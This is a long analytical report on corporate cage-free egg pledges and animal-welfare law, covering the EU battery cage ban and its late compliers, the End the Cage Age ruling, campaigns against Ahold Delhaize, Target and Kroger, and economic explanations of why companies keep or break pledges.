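The influence of state laws on pledges is easier to see. Arizona's voters banned crates for pregnant pigs and veal calves in November 2006, with 62% in favor. Two months later, two of the country's largest veal producers announced that they would abandon the crates, and Smithfield made its pledge on gestation stalls the same month. In 2012, the year the Arizona ban took effect, the meat company Hormel promised to convert its pig farms in Colorado and Wyoming as well, according to Shields and colleagues. Shields and colleagues worked for the group that ran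 the Arizona campaign, and the companies may have had other reasons for their decisions. But Hormel's promise went beyond what Arizona could require, so counting it only as the effect of a pledge would probably understate what the law did.

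## The EU battery cage ban of 2012 and the countries that missed it

Most of the laws in Mendez and Peacock's data took effect in 2012, when the European Union's ban on battery cages began. Farmers had known the date for more than a decade, but about 46 million hens, or one in eight, were still in illegal cages that January. Binding law can therefore leave a compliance gap too, though this one was smaller than the gap the American pledges left. By the spring of 2013, only two countries were still not complying with the ban.

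### What the directive required

In 1999, the EU agreed to ban battery cages, called "unenriched" cages in Directive 1999/74/EC, from January 1, 2012. From that date, farmers could use only cage-free systems and enriched cages. Because the ban was set by a directive, every member country had to achieve it through its own national law.

British farmers complied by installing large enriched cages, called "colony" cages, that hold 40 to 80 birds, according to the egg industry's account, Egg Info's *Welfare of Laying Hens Directive*. *European Union Bans Battery Cages for Egg-Laying Hens* (Food Safety News, 2012) puts the estimated cost of replacing the old cages at £400 million. Despite this cost, the directive required less than a cage-free pledge does, because it still allowed cages.

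The directive also required countries to write it into national law by January 1, 2002. Just Food's *EU four countries taken to court over welfare of laying hens* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, took Austria, Belgium, Greece and Italy to court for failing to do so. Three of those four also missed the 2012 deadline, and Greece and Italy were the last to comply.

### The countries that were late

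In April 2011, less than nine months before the ban took effect, more than a third of Europe's laying hens were still in the cages it would outlaw, according to *Thirteen EU countries face possible cage ban charges* (2012), a Reuters report carried by eFeedLink. That October John Dalli, the commissioner in charge, admitted that many countries would be late. *Eggs from 'conventional cages'* (2011), by the Northern Irish member of the European Parliament de Brún, notes that several had sent him no figures and that Spain wanted an extension until 2014. In November, Dalli forecast that more than 51 million hens in 11 countries would be in illegal cages when the ban took effect. He refused to allow more time, according to Agence Europe's *Laying hens* (2011).

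Poultry World's *14 EU member states fail to meet hen welfare deadline* (January 12, 2012) listed the countries that had missed the deadline: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania and Spain. According to ARC2020, a group that follows European farm policy, Britain had boasted of full compliance but then had to report that some of its farms had not finished converting.

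That month, the Commission put the number of hens in illegal cages at about 46 million out of 363 million, Compassion in World Farming (2012) reported. Nearly five months after the ban began, the Commission's figure was almost 50 million, or one in seven, according to ARC2020's *12 EU States fail to comply with hen welfare standards*. The figure probably rose because the Commission had better data by then, since several countries had reported nothing before the deadline. Farmers are unlikely to have been putting more hens into illegal cages.

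As with company pledges, the size of the failure depends on what is counted. By the Commission's list, only 13 of the 27 member countries (48%) had complied, but about 87% of the hens were in legal housing.

### From formal notice to judgment

The Commission acts against the country, since it cannot fine a farmer or close a barn. It follows a fixed series of steps, each of which gives the government another chance to comply.

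| Date | Step | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2011 | Public warnings | All that expected to be late |
| January 26, 2012 | Letter of formal notice, with two months to reply | The 14 above except Malta |
| June 21, 2012 | Reasoned opinion, the last step before court | Belgium, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain |
| April 2013 | Decision to go to the Court of Justice | Greece and Italy |
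| May 22, 2014 | Judgment against Italy | Italy |
| September 2014 | Judgment against Greece | Greece |

By April 2012, only Romania among the 13 had taken suitable measures, according to Agence Europe's *Laying hens* (2012). Bulgaria and Latvia were also off the list by June, when the Commission sent the reasoned opinions reproduced in PoultryMed's *EC steps up calls urging 10 Member States to implement ban* (2012). Lack of time doesn't explain well which countries finished last, because these three joined the EU after 2003 and had fewer years to prepare than Greece or Italy, which had helped adopt the directive in 1999.

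Another eight countries dropped out of the proceedings before the Commission went to court, according to EuropaWire's *EC refers Greece and Italy to Court for failure to enforce ban* (2013). Italy still had 12 million hens in illegal cages at the end of 2012, according to Compassion in World Farming (2014). The Commission filed its case against Italy on June 20, 2013, and the judges ruled 11 months later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Sentenza della Corte (Nona Sezione)* (2014). Italy did not deny breaking the law but argued that it had not had enough time to prosecute the farms.

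Italy had complied by the time of the judgment and had to pay only legal costs, according to WATTAgNet's *Italy found guilty of non-compliance with cage ban*. Greece lost its case that September and also paid only costs. In *Greece gets away with it* (2014), Compassion in World Farming blamed the court for not fining a government that had defied the ban for more than two years.

The blame seems misplaced. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities* explains that a country faces a financial penalty only if it ignores a first judgment and is taken to court again. Farmers Weekly's *Greece guilty of flouting hen welfare rules* pointed out that the Commission had not asked for a fine. The Commission does not appear to have brought a second case against either country.

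Full compliance took more than two years. Italy was still breaking the law in mid-2013 but had stopped by May 2014. The date when the last Greek farm converted is less clear. A 2016 Commission report, summarized by the European Parliament, found that noticeably more farms met EU welfare rules.

### Illegal eggs on the market

Farmers who had converted on time were now competing with farmers who had not spent the money to do so. After the judgment against Greece, farmers' groups complained that the country had produced illegal eggs for years without consequences, according to WATTAgNet's *Greece found guilty of being in breach of European cage ban*.

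Some farmers who missed the deadline had received bad advice. In Animal Welfare and Trade's *Greece and Italy taken to EU Court of Justice over battery cages*, a campaigner recalls warning farmers in the years before the ban that their countries could face fines. The campaigner also recalls that some farmers' organizations and politicians, especially in southern Europe, said they were arranging exemptions and the ban would never take place. Anyone who believed this and did nothing went on using the old cages for another year or two, and Arizona's postponements similarly benefited those who waited.

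The Commission received a European Parliament (2011) question about what would happen to the late farmers' eggs, since nobody could legally sell them in the EU. At about 300 eggs per hen per year, 46 million hens lay roughly 38 million eggs a day, and destroying that many was hardly realistic. Buyers also could not tell these eggs from legal ones, because EU rules give eggs from battery cages and enriched cages the same stamped code. The British government considered but rejected an import ban, and relied largely on supermarkets and food manufacturers that had said they would not buy the eggs. Enforcement of a binding law therefore depended partly on companies' voluntary promises.

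### Comparing the law with the pledges

At the deadline, 13% of European hens were in housing that broke the law. The equivalent gap in the United States was 29 percentage points. This comparison overstates the law's advantage, because European farmers could comply by buying bigger cages, while American farmers had to build or refit barns for loose hens.

The EU and the United States differ more clearly in how quickly farmers changed near the deadline. If a third of the EU's 363 million hens were in battery cages in April 2011, that was about 121 million. By January 2012 there were about 46 million, so farmers had moved or removed some 75 million hens in nine months. The April figure relied on incomplete national reports, but even if it was far off, farmers still rushed to meet the deadline. In the United States, the cage-free share rose by less than one percentage point around the 2025 deadline.

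One reason is that the directive applied to the farmers, who own the cages, rather than the companies that buy the eggs. A farmer in France therefore did not need to guess whether customers would keep their pledges.

Under the law, national authorities also inspected farms, and the Commission's own experts checked the quality of those inspections. EggTrack and ChickenWatch, by contrast, depend mostly on what companies publish. The requirement that governments report to the Commission worked less well. Several sent nothing before the deadline, much like the three in ten large companies that publish no progress. But the Commission could start legal proceedings against a country that didn't report, whereas a campaign group can only complain about a company.

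The effect of penalties is harder to assess, because neither government taken to court had to pay a fine. The threat may still have influenced the eight countries that complied between the reasoned opinions and the court cases. Farmers also risked prosecution at home and the loss of their right to sell. Animal Welfare and Trade's *Greece and Italy guilty of breaching hen welfare directive* reports that both countries escaped fines despite having had 13 years to comply, which can't have encouraged other countries to meet later EU deadlines.

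The most important difference between the ban and company pledges was probably that nobody could withdraw from the ban. Spain asked for two more years and did not get them, whereas Kroger and Walmart could revise their own pledges. Greece was very late, but its obligation did not change, and its farmers would have gained nothing by announcing a new target.

The European gap took somewhat over two years to close, and the American deadline passed only 11 months ago, so it is too early to compare how long the two gaps last. A fair comparison will be possible by the middle of 2028.

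The directive also did nothing to move hens out of enriched cages. About 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, lived in them in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Stricter national laws, supermarkets and company pledges account for much of the move to cage-free housing since 2012.

### The Commission's missed promise

The Commission held countries to the 2012 deadline but later missed one of its own. In 2018, it registered "End the Cage Age", a European citizens' initiative that sought a ban on cages for hens, pigs, rabbits and several other farmed animals. About 1.4 million people signed the petition, and the rules for such initiatives required the Commission to respond. On June 30, 2021, the Commission said it intended to propose, by the end of 2023, a ban covering all those animals.

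The Commission proposed nothing. The petition's organizers asked for a new date, and in February 2024 the Commission replied that it still intended to act but gave no timetable. The organizers sued the next month. At a hearing in March 2026, the Commission argued that its timeline had been "indicative and not binding", according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*.

On November 25, 2026, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled for the organizers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that the Commission must tell citizens when it will act on a petition, as long as it intends to act, and must set a new date if the first one passes. The judges rejected a separate request for access to the Commission's files. The Commission has a little over two months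 to appeal.

The EU court ruled that the Commission broke its duty to publish a new timeline, but that duty lasts only while the Commission still intends to act. The ruling is therefore narrower than the claim by one of the organizers, quoted in Apelblat's *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), that a promise made to citizens "is not optional". The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the court did not order a ban on cages, and warns that the Commission may now avoid giving dates when it answers petitions. Consumer lawsuits over company pledges have the same weakness.

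The Commission may now deliver some of what it promised. In July 2026 it announced new rules for hens and broilers by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, but left out ducks and rabbits, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). Its work program for 2027, published in November, omits these revisions. But a draft of the poultry law has leaked, and the Commission is due to present the proposal on December 9, 2026.

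The draft would give farmers who already have cages 12 years to go cage-free, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. New or refurbished units would have to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Imports would have to meet comparable standards, which partly answers the complaint about cheap illegal eggs. The Commission estimates the extra production cost at 0.3 euro cents per egg, a third of it for ending the killing of male chicks. If this is an average across all eggs, farms that still use cages would pay more than that per egg, because about two-thirds of hens are already cage-free.

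The text could still change within the Commission, and then the European Parliament and national governments must agree to it. Campaigners call the 12 years "far too long", and the experience of the first ban supports them. More than 11 years into that transition, over a third of hens were still in the old cages, and a large share of them moved only in the last months. The rule for new and refurbished units should lead some farmers to convert sooner this time. But a farmer who bought enriched cages in 2011 to comply with the first ban could keep using them until 2040, when they would be 29 years old.

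## Campaigning again after a missed deadline

Campaigners can rarely take a company to court for missing a voluntary deadline, whereas the European Commission could take Greece to court for missing its deadline. Campaigners' main way to penalize a company is a re-campaign, a new pressure campaign over a pledge the company has already made. Some companies have given in to a re-campaign within a day, while Kroger has held out for seven months.

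### From asking to accusing

When a company misses its deadline to stop buying caged eggs, advocates can demand that it do what it publicly promised and accuse it of bad faith, whereas in a first campaign they have to convince it that it should stop. The Humane League's *Make Harris Teeter keep its word*, a campaign against a North Carolina supermarket chain that Kroger owns, opens with the words "You promised." This argument may appeal to shoppers who have no strong views about hens but dislike companies that break their word.

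A new deadline alone gives little assurance when a company has just missed one, so campaigners usually settle for a dated plan with intermediate targets and progress figures published every year. The company has also learned from the first campaign that protests stop when it makes a promise.

### Marriott, Hilton and Best Western

The earliest repeat campaigns were very short. Marriott made a pledge in December 2018, less than 48 hours after the public campaign began, according to The Humane League's *Victory!* (2018). It promised to use only cage-free eggs at all its hotels worldwide by 2025 and to report its progress every year.

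Public News Service (2015) reported that Hilton had promised in 2015 to switch all its hotels by December 31, 2017. Animal Equality (2019) describes the earlier pledges more narrowly, as covering some brands in 19 of the 106 countries where Hilton operated, and says the company did not follow through. The campaign against Hilton in May 2019 lasted less than 24 hours and ended when the company made a worldwide pledge.

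The 63 groups behind that campaign then concentrated on Best Western, according to The Humane League's *Victory!* (2019). Best Western had only one cage-free pledge, in France, so this was the first campaign for most of its hotels. According to The Humane League, six weeks later the company made a worldwide cage-free pledge with a 2025 deadline and promised yearly reports.

These companies probably gave in quickly because a promise due in six years required little of them at the time. By June 2025, Bollard and Buckland judged that Hilton was making good progress. Marriott was publishing its figures but had quietly removed its pledge to reach 100%. Best Western still said it would finish by December, although it had not reported progress in years. Campaigners launched new campaigns against both Marriott and Best Western.

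Like Best Western, the sandwich chain Subway insisted that it would meet its deadline but published nothing. American advocates chose Subway and Ahold Delhaize as their first two targets in 2025.

### Ahold Delhaize's third deadline

The Dutch-Belgian company Ahold Delhaize has more than 2,000 American supermarkets, including those of Food Lion, Stop & Shop, Giant and Hannaford. According to Sustainable Food Business' *Ahold Delhaize publishes cage-free timeline across US operations following activist pressure*, it pledged in 2016 to make its own-brand eggs cage-free by 2022, and in 2019 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) says it made the 2025 pledge in 2016. The company missed both deadlines.

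On December 9, 2024, Ahold Delhaize USA (2024) announced that it would not meet its targets because of supply, affordability and customer demand. Its new targets were for 70% of the shell eggs it sold to be cage-free by the end of 2030, and 100% by the end of 2032.

Many of the largest American animal-welfare groups campaigned against the company over the next year. They held hundreds of protests, released nearly a dozen undercover investigations, protested at the head office near Amsterdam, and ran Super Bowl advertisements in New England, where the company has many stores. In November 2025, Mercy For Animals took a petition to Hannaford's headquarters in Maine, accompanied by a state legislator. Vox describes the campaign as a test of whether public pressure could still change companies' behavior. Several companies had missed their deadlines and seemed in no hurry to follow through, and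 few other states looked likely to pass cage-free laws.

On March 3, 2026, Ahold Delhaize and the campaigners reached an agreement. Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026) sets out the targets:

| Year | Cut in caged products since 2025 | Cage-free share of egg products offered | Cage-free share of eggs sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | – | 65% | 29% |
| 2026 | 30% | 75% | 35% |
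| 2028 | 60% | 85% | 56% |
| 2030 | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| 2032 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The company also promised to report every year and, by the end of September 2026, to mark cage-free eggs with shelf tags in every store. The 2032 targets depend on the rules of WIC, a federal food benefits program that does not cover cage-free eggs in some states.

The table shows why some reports of the agreement give a target of 75% by 2026 and others 70% by 2030. The 75% is a share of the different egg products on the shelf, while the 70% is a share of the cartons sold. Suppose a store offers 20 kinds of eggs, 13 of them cage-free. Then 65% of its egg products are cage-free, but if shoppers mostly pick the seven cheaper caged kinds, cage-free eggs may make up only 29% of cartons sold. The average caged product would then sell more than four times as many cartons as the average cage-free one.

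The share of cartons sold reflects the number of hens in cages much more closely than the share of products does. The store could reach 75% of products by adding eight slow-selling cage-free kinds and removing nothing. The agreement also requires a 30% cut in caged products, which makes this harder. But if the store replaced two of its seven caged kinds with cage-free ones, it would reach 75% and nearly meet the required cut.

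Campaigners somewhat overstate what they won. *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition* (Greene, 2026) lists yearly reporting among Mercy For Animals' gains, and Vox says the company had not previously agreed to regular updates. But Ahold Delhaize had promised yearly reports in its December 2024 announcement, and it was already planning to test signs in its stores. Seven months before the agreement, it also published *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2025), which said that 65% of the eggs on offer were cage-free but did not give their share of sales.

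The main gains were the targets for 2026 and 2028 and the schedule for removing caged products, but the final date did not change. A company spokesperson told Vox that it had "shared more detail about our previously announced plans". Josh Balk, whose Accountability Board took part in the campaign, called the difference "night and day".

The schedule will still be hard to keep. Cage-free eggs rose four percentage points, from 25% of sales in 2024 to 29% in 2025. Ahold Delhaize needs to gain about ten points a year between 2026 and 2028, and 15 points a year in the schedule's last two years.

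### Target's new plan

The day after the Ahold Delhaize agreement, The Humane League urged Kroger and Target to follow (Wagner, 2026, *The Humane League Marks Major Win As Ahold Delhaize Advances Cage-Free Sourcing*). Target renewed its pledge in April, with a new deadline of 2030.

According to Target's *Animal Welfare* page, more than 600 of its roughly 2,000 stores already sold only cage-free eggs, and at least 200 more would do so in October 2026. In another 300 stores, one of its two main caged own-brand products would become cage-free. All eggs from national brands are due to be cage-free by the end of the year. Target expects cage-free eggs to make up 57% to 61% of the cartons it sells by then, 71% to 84% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. It also promised yearly reports, signs in every store and new cartons that make its cage-free eggs easy to recognize.

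Target now reports cage-free eggs as a share of eggs sold instead of a share of egg revenue. The Humane League's *Grocery Giants Are Making Good On Their Promises To Hens* calls this a clearer measure because cage-free eggs usually cost more. The change probably explains why Target's figure appears to have fallen from about 70% in 2023 to "over half". At the Chicago prices Bollard found, a store where 55% of the cartons sold were cage-free would get 66% of its egg revenue from them.

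The plan leaves Target room to fall short. Target says it will reach 100% "barring similar large-scale disruptions" to those caused by bird flu, but doesn't say how large a disruption would count. It calls the yearly ranges projections that it will refine, and they also depend on WIC rules. The 600 stores are weak evidence of voluntary progress, since Humane World for Animals' *Target renews, strengthens plan to sell only eggs from cage-free hens* says they are cage-free largely because of state laws. Stores that Target converts in states without such laws will be better evidence.

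Target set a new deadline within two months of the Ahold Delhaize agreement, but Humane World's campaign against Target and the recovery in egg supply probably both contributed. Humane World had been campaigning since the previous summer, when it delivered more than 195,000 signatures to Target's headquarters. Target had blamed bird flu for missing its earlier deadline, and by the time it set the new one, supply was recovering and egg prices had fallen sharply.

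### Kroger holds out

Kroger, the second-largest American grocer, made its first pledge in 2016, a day after The Humane League began a campaign against it. According to The Daily Meal's *Kroger Supermarket Chain Will Switch to 100 Percent Cage-Free Eggs by 2025*, 15% of Kroger's eggs were cage-free in 2015. Kroger repeated the promise in 2018 but in 2022 cut its target to 70% by 2030. CityBeat (2026) quotes the company as saying in 2022 that the supply of cage-free eggs "continues to outpace customer demand", so by the company's account a shortage of eggs was not the problem then.

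Animal Equality and other groups began a new campaign against Kroger in May 2026. Protesters stood outside the company's Cincinnati headquarters with drums and whistles every morning and afternoon as employees arrived and left. The campaigners also pressured individual directors and asked other companies to remove Kroger's leaders from their boards. The Humane League protested at Harris Teeter stores in June, and by late November its campaign there included a television advertisement. In July, Bohrson (2026) announced in *Atlanta and Chicago Press Kroger to Restore Its Cage-Free Commitment* that Mercy For Animals was taking the campaign to two of Kroger's most important markets.

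On September 23, eight activists chained themselves to the entrance of Kroger's headquarters. Police arrested them and a ninth activist who was acting as a mediator, according to *Kroger chose cages. Now it's facing a global reckoning* (McInnis, 2026). *Protesters arrested outside Kroger headquarters speak to motives, next steps* (Steffen, 2026), a local news story, also reports nine arrests. In October, activists confronted a board member in New York on the day of Kroger's annual investor meeting.

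None of this has changed Kroger's policy. As of its November 7 update, Animal Equality's *Greg Foran* (2026) still asked supporters to email the chief executive and demand that he meet the group. The campaign has also targeted Keith Dailey, an executive who helps shape the company's public image.

Kroger's May statement, *Laying Hen Welfare* (2026), says the company welcomes "respectful, constructive dialogue". It argues that its cage-free eggs cost about 30% more to produce and that a faster switch would hurt its poorest customers most. The 30% figure is believable, but it would explain only part of the extra dollar that Bollard found Kroger charging for cage-free eggs. Kroger could therefore spare poorer customers much of the cost by taking less profit.

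Kroger's target for 2030 is 70%, the same as Ahold Delhaize's. Advocates celebrate Ahold Delhaize and protest against Kroger because Ahold Delhaize has also promised to reach 100% and to meet interim targets. In its statement, Kroger does not give its current percentage or specify whether the 70% refers to cartons, products or revenue.

### Companies that are walking away

In 2026, The Humane League's "Fair and Fowl" campaign accused six international companies of abandoning their cage-free pledges: Unilever, the grocer Aldi Süd, Norwegian Cruise Line, Wyndham Hotels, the airline caterer LSG Group and the bakery-café chain Le Pain Quotidien. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* says some had deleted their deadlines and others had stopped reporting, but it doesn't specify which companies did which. It quotes no replies from the companies.

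Unilever has been open about ending its worldwide pledge. But Aldi Süd, which runs the American Aldi stores and already faces a lawsuit from Animal Outlook, has not explained itself publicly.

The Humane League tells supporters that these companies are exceptions because the "vast majority" of global food brands have met their targets or are on the way. That claim is generous, since by February 2026 companies had reported fulfilling only about a third of the pledges due in 2025, and Bollard and Buckland wrote that hundreds were trying to get out of theirs.

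According to Ferneyhough, in *The only big supermarket without a cage-free commitment*, the British supermarket chain Iceland restored its cage-free promise after a campaign, while its smaller competitor Farmfoods dropped its own. Ferneyhough works for The Humane League UK, which started a petition against Farmfoods and says the chain's caged eggs cost as much as free-range eggs at some other supermarkets.

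### Whether a new date rewards delay

Ahold Delhaize missed its deadline, faced a year of protests and then received public praise for a plan that ends seven years late. Costco had nearly finished on time and got little for it. A grocer comparing the two could reasonably conclude that it is better to wait. The delay also means that several generations of hens will pass through cages that Ahold Delhaize had promised to stop using by 2025, since a laying hen lives for about a year and a half to two years.

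Advocates can answer that getting the eggs by 2025 was never an option, because the company had moved its deadline to 2032 before the campaign began. Without a campaign, it could have kept that date and done little until 2030. Now it has to show 35% for 2026. If it reports 31% instead, campaigners will know in early 2027, with almost six years left to press it. Under the original pledge, they had to wait until the company admitted failure a year before the deadline.

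This is a good argument for milestones, but only if the company keeps publishing its figures. The hotel groups had also promised yearly reports. Best Western stopped publishing its progress, and Marriott kept reporting but dropped the 100% target its figures were measured against. Hilton has done much better on its second promise. Ahold Delhaize's plan may work better than the hotels' pledges because it is more detailed, while theirs had no intermediate targets.

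The agreement therefore looks worth having, provided campaigners treat a missed milestone as seriously as a missed deadline. If they excuse a missed 2026 target because the company is roughly on course, later targets will be less effective. Campaigners could also reduce the reward for delay by saving their praise until the company reports results.

### Too many companies at once

A campaign on this scale takes many people. Most of the larger American groups spent a year on Ahold Delhaize alone, and around 700 of the pledges due in 2025 had no report of fulfillment by February 2026. If the movement won three such campaigns a year, it would need more than 200 years to cover all of those pledges.

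In 2019, Šimčikas wanted groups to act together against the first companies to break their pledges, such as Sainsbury's, while such cases were still rare enough to attract attention. Later campaigners could then have pointed to what happened to those companies. He also warned that this might lead companies that feared bad press to choose later deadlines for new pledges.

Companies can also make the problem worse by dropping a pledge together. The eight British restaurant companies that left the Better Chicken Commitment in 2026 did so on the same day, which split the criticism among them.

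Still, campaigners don't need to pursue every company, because a few large grocers buy so many of the eggs. Animal Equality says Kroger's decision keeps up to 12 million hens a year in cages, and The Humane League says more than five million are caged in Ahold Delhaize's supply chain. In July 2026, the United States had about 74 million fewer cage-free hens than the pledges required. By the campaigners' figures, these two companies could account for nearly a quarter of the shortfall.

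It therefore makes sense to concentrate on the largest grocers, but doing so leaves hundreds of smaller companies with little to fear. The Humane League's appeal against six companies at once is one way to reach more of them. Asking supporters to email several executives from a single web page takes far less work than a year of protests, but it is much easier for a company to ignore.

The other hope is that companies will give in when they see what happened to a competitor. Whether they do depends heavily on Kroger. Ahold Delhaize held out for about a year, so seven months without a result at Kroger does not mean the campaign has failed. But with every month that Kroger refuses to meet the campaigners, other grocers have more reason to think they could refuse too.

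## Why firms keep or drop a pledge when pressure fades

Kroger has so far endured seven months of protests rather than restore its cage-free pledge. Comparing what a company would pay to keep its pledge with what it risks by breaking it can help explain such decisions. This comparison explains much of the egg and chicken record, but not why companies with similar costs sometimes behave differently.

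### The cost of keeping and the cost of breaking

In the simplest model, a company keeps its pledge if C < p × D + G. C is the yearly cost of complying, and p is the chance that someone will catch and punish the company for breaking the pledge. D is the damage the punishment would do, and G is what the company gains from keeping its word, such as more loyal customers.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Going cage-free would cost a grocer $50 million a year: $20 million in higher egg prices and $30 million in profit lost to rivals that still sell caged eggs. If it breaks its pledge, there is a 40% chance of a campaign that would cost it $60 million, so the expected damage is $24 million. Keeping the pledge would avoid that damage and bring in $10 million, for a total benefit of $34 million. The grocer breaks the pledge because this is less than the $50 million cost of keeping it.

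When the grocer made its pledge, campaigners were already outside its stores, so the chance of a campaign (p) was 100% and breaking the pledge would have cost it $70 million. Under that pressure it would have gone cage-free, but it won't once the chance of a new campaign falls below two-thirds.

| Situation (invented numbers, $ million a year) | Cost of keeping | Expected damage from breaking | Gain from keeping | Decision |
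|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 | 24 | 10 | Break |
| A law makes rivals go cage-free too | 20 | 24 | 10 | Keep |
| The grocer has already signed a long contract for cage-free eggs | 30 | 24 | 10 | Keep |
| It has the contract, but many companies default together | 30 | 1 | 10 | Break |

The law helps because rivals can no longer undercut the grocer. In practice, it would also punish the grocer for selling caged eggs. The contract helps because the grocer owes the extra $20 million for eggs whether or not it keeps the pledge. If many companies break their pledges at the same time, campaigners and the press can give each one less attention, so in the example the chance of punishment falls to 5% and the damage to $20 million.

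Each default therefore makes the next one safer, so a few early ones could set off many more.

### Six explanations

The model covers cost and reputation. Other explanations put more weight on habit, competitors or the people in charge.

| Explanation | What it predicts | The egg and chicken record |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Companies fail where complying is expensive or rivals can undercut them | Grocers did worse than manufacturers, and hotels did worse where cage-free eggs cost more |
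| Reputation | Companies keep the promises that the public notices | British companies gave chickens more space but rarely changed the breed |
| Habit and sunk investment | Companies that start early finish | Costco and McDonald's did, or nearly did |
| Imitation | Companies pledge and default in clusters | Fourteen grocers set dates within three weeks, and eight restaurant companies left the BCC on one day |
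| New executives | Pledges lapse after a change of leadership | No one appears to have checked |
| No intention to act | Little progress from the start | Fits Chick-fil-A, but not Target or Smithfield |

Production costs rise by a similar percentage for cage-free eggs and BCC chicken, so the cost of a pledge must include more than production. Bollard suspected in 2019 that supermarkets were using caged eggs as loss leaders, goods sold very cheaply to attract shoppers. A grocer that went cage-free alone would lose this way of attracting shoppers, as well as the high profit on cage-free cartons. The campaigners who spoke to Faunalytics also blamed money, fear of risk and a reluctance to go first.

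But cost doesn't explain why four American caterers deleted their cage-free policies when five competitors with similar businesses had fulfilled theirs.

### How often companies pay for failing

The best evidence on punishment for missed pledges comes from climate targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies whose greenhouse gas emissions targets ended in 2020. By the companies' own figures, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) failed. The other 320 (31%) never disclosed the result.

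The media covered only three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Companies that failed saw no significant change in their share price, media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet announcing the targets had improved their media coverage and environmental ratings.

Three out of 88 is about 3%. At those odds, the invented grocer's expected damage would fall from $24 million to about $2 million. Most companies met their climate targets anyway, so fear of punishment was probably not the main reason. Many targets may have been cheap to meet. Health care and financial companies, which emit relatively little, did best, while materials and energy companies did worst. But the targets that companies missed were no more ambitious than the ones they met.

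Press coverage of a missed target may still hurt a company. After news articles about missed targets at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, their shares fell by 5.8% and 4.2% more than the researchers' market benchmark predicted. This is weak evidence, because there are only two cases and both companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. A company that stays silent is much less likely to attract such an article, so companies have a good reason to delete a target before they miss it.

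More pressure might even lead companies to drop targets quietly. Targets disappeared more often in countries that put a price on carbon emissions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. But companies whose emissions got more media coverage met more of their targets and dropped fewer.

The British chicken industry's record fits the reputation explanation well. The Humane League UK estimates that about 80% of production now meets the BCC's limit on crowding and that 95% of birds have natural light and some enrichment, but only about 10% are slower-growing breeds. In its January 2026 survey of 754 people, most said chicken welfare mattered to them, but far fewer knew about fast-growing breeds. But changing the breed is also the most expensive requirement, so an explanation based on cost would predict the same result.

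### Early starters and imitators

Companies that started early tended to finish. Cage-free eggs rose from 26% of Costco's egg sales in 2015 to 89% in 2019, when McDonald's was at 33% and Walmart at 14%. Perhaps each contract and converted barn made the pledge harder to abandon. But a company with low costs, or one that fully meant its promise, would also have started early.

Sunk investment also has limits as a reason to keep a pledge. By 2019 British farmers were removing expensive enriched cages because buyers no longer wanted the eggs. Some American farmers were installing combination systems, which would let them return to caging hens if demand for cage-free eggs disappeared. Farmers put up most of the money for cage-free housing, so a grocer without a long contract can drop its pledge and leave them to bear the cost.

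When several firms drop a pledge, it is hard to tell whether they copied each other or faced the same problem. The British restaurant companies that left the Better Chicken Commitment with KFC may have copied KFC's earlier retreat on breeds, or they may all have faced the same shortage of slower-growing birds. Leaving together also spread the blame, which gave them a reason to coordinate even if none was copying another.

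Older research on a very different kind of promise suggests that learning plays a role. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied large American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares at a time when investors wanted more control over managers. Some never carried out the plans, more often where top executives had power over the board and where experience or social connections had shown powerful people that a company could announce a plan without following it. This makes it plausible that grocers learned from Walmart and Kroger in 2022. The study is weaker evidence about new executives, because it measured how much power executives had, not whether they had just arrived.

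### Faking it or muddling through

Researchers call a gap between a company's policy and its practice "decoupling". In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) compared 17 multinationals, matching those that carried out their social responsibility policies with similar ones that did not. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners and regulators.

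Some companies were faking it, with managers deliberately doing less than they had promised because outsiders couldn't see inside the company. Others were muddling through. Outsiders wanted conflicting things from them, managers disagreed about how to respond, and each part of the company acted independently, without anyone planning to deceive.

Several of the hotel groups look more disorganized than dishonest, since some local hotels didn't know about their company's cage-free pledge. A company that publishes nothing could be either. The difference matters to campaigners because published figures make dishonesty harder, but a disorganized company also needs someone at head office with the authority to change what its hotels buy.

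*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of this research, argues that it has become more common for a company to carry out its policy without achieving the policy's purpose. For example, a trader could keep a pledge to buy soy only from old farmland but save no trees, because other buyers take the soy from newly cleared forest.

### Deforestation pledges

Companies have also pledged to stop buying goods produced on newly cleared forest land. Forest Trends' *More Companies Reporting Progress toward Deforestation-free Supply Chains* (2017) counted 760 such pledges by 447 companies. One in five (151, according to *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments*) was dormant, meaning that the company had never reported any progress and the pledge's deadline had passed or never existed.

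The newest figures are not much better. Global Canopy's *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026) assesses the 500 companies with the most influence on deforestation, and concludes that they missed the prominent 2025 targets. Only 24% report that more than half of their supply of even one commodity is free of deforestation and other clearance of natural land. The results vary widely by commodity:

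| Commodity | Companies with a deforestation pledge | Companies reporting that over half their supply is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Palm oil | 76% | 40% |
| Timber | 75% | 14% |
| Cocoa | 56% | 9% |
| Soy | 48% | 7% |
| Rubber | 41% | 0% |
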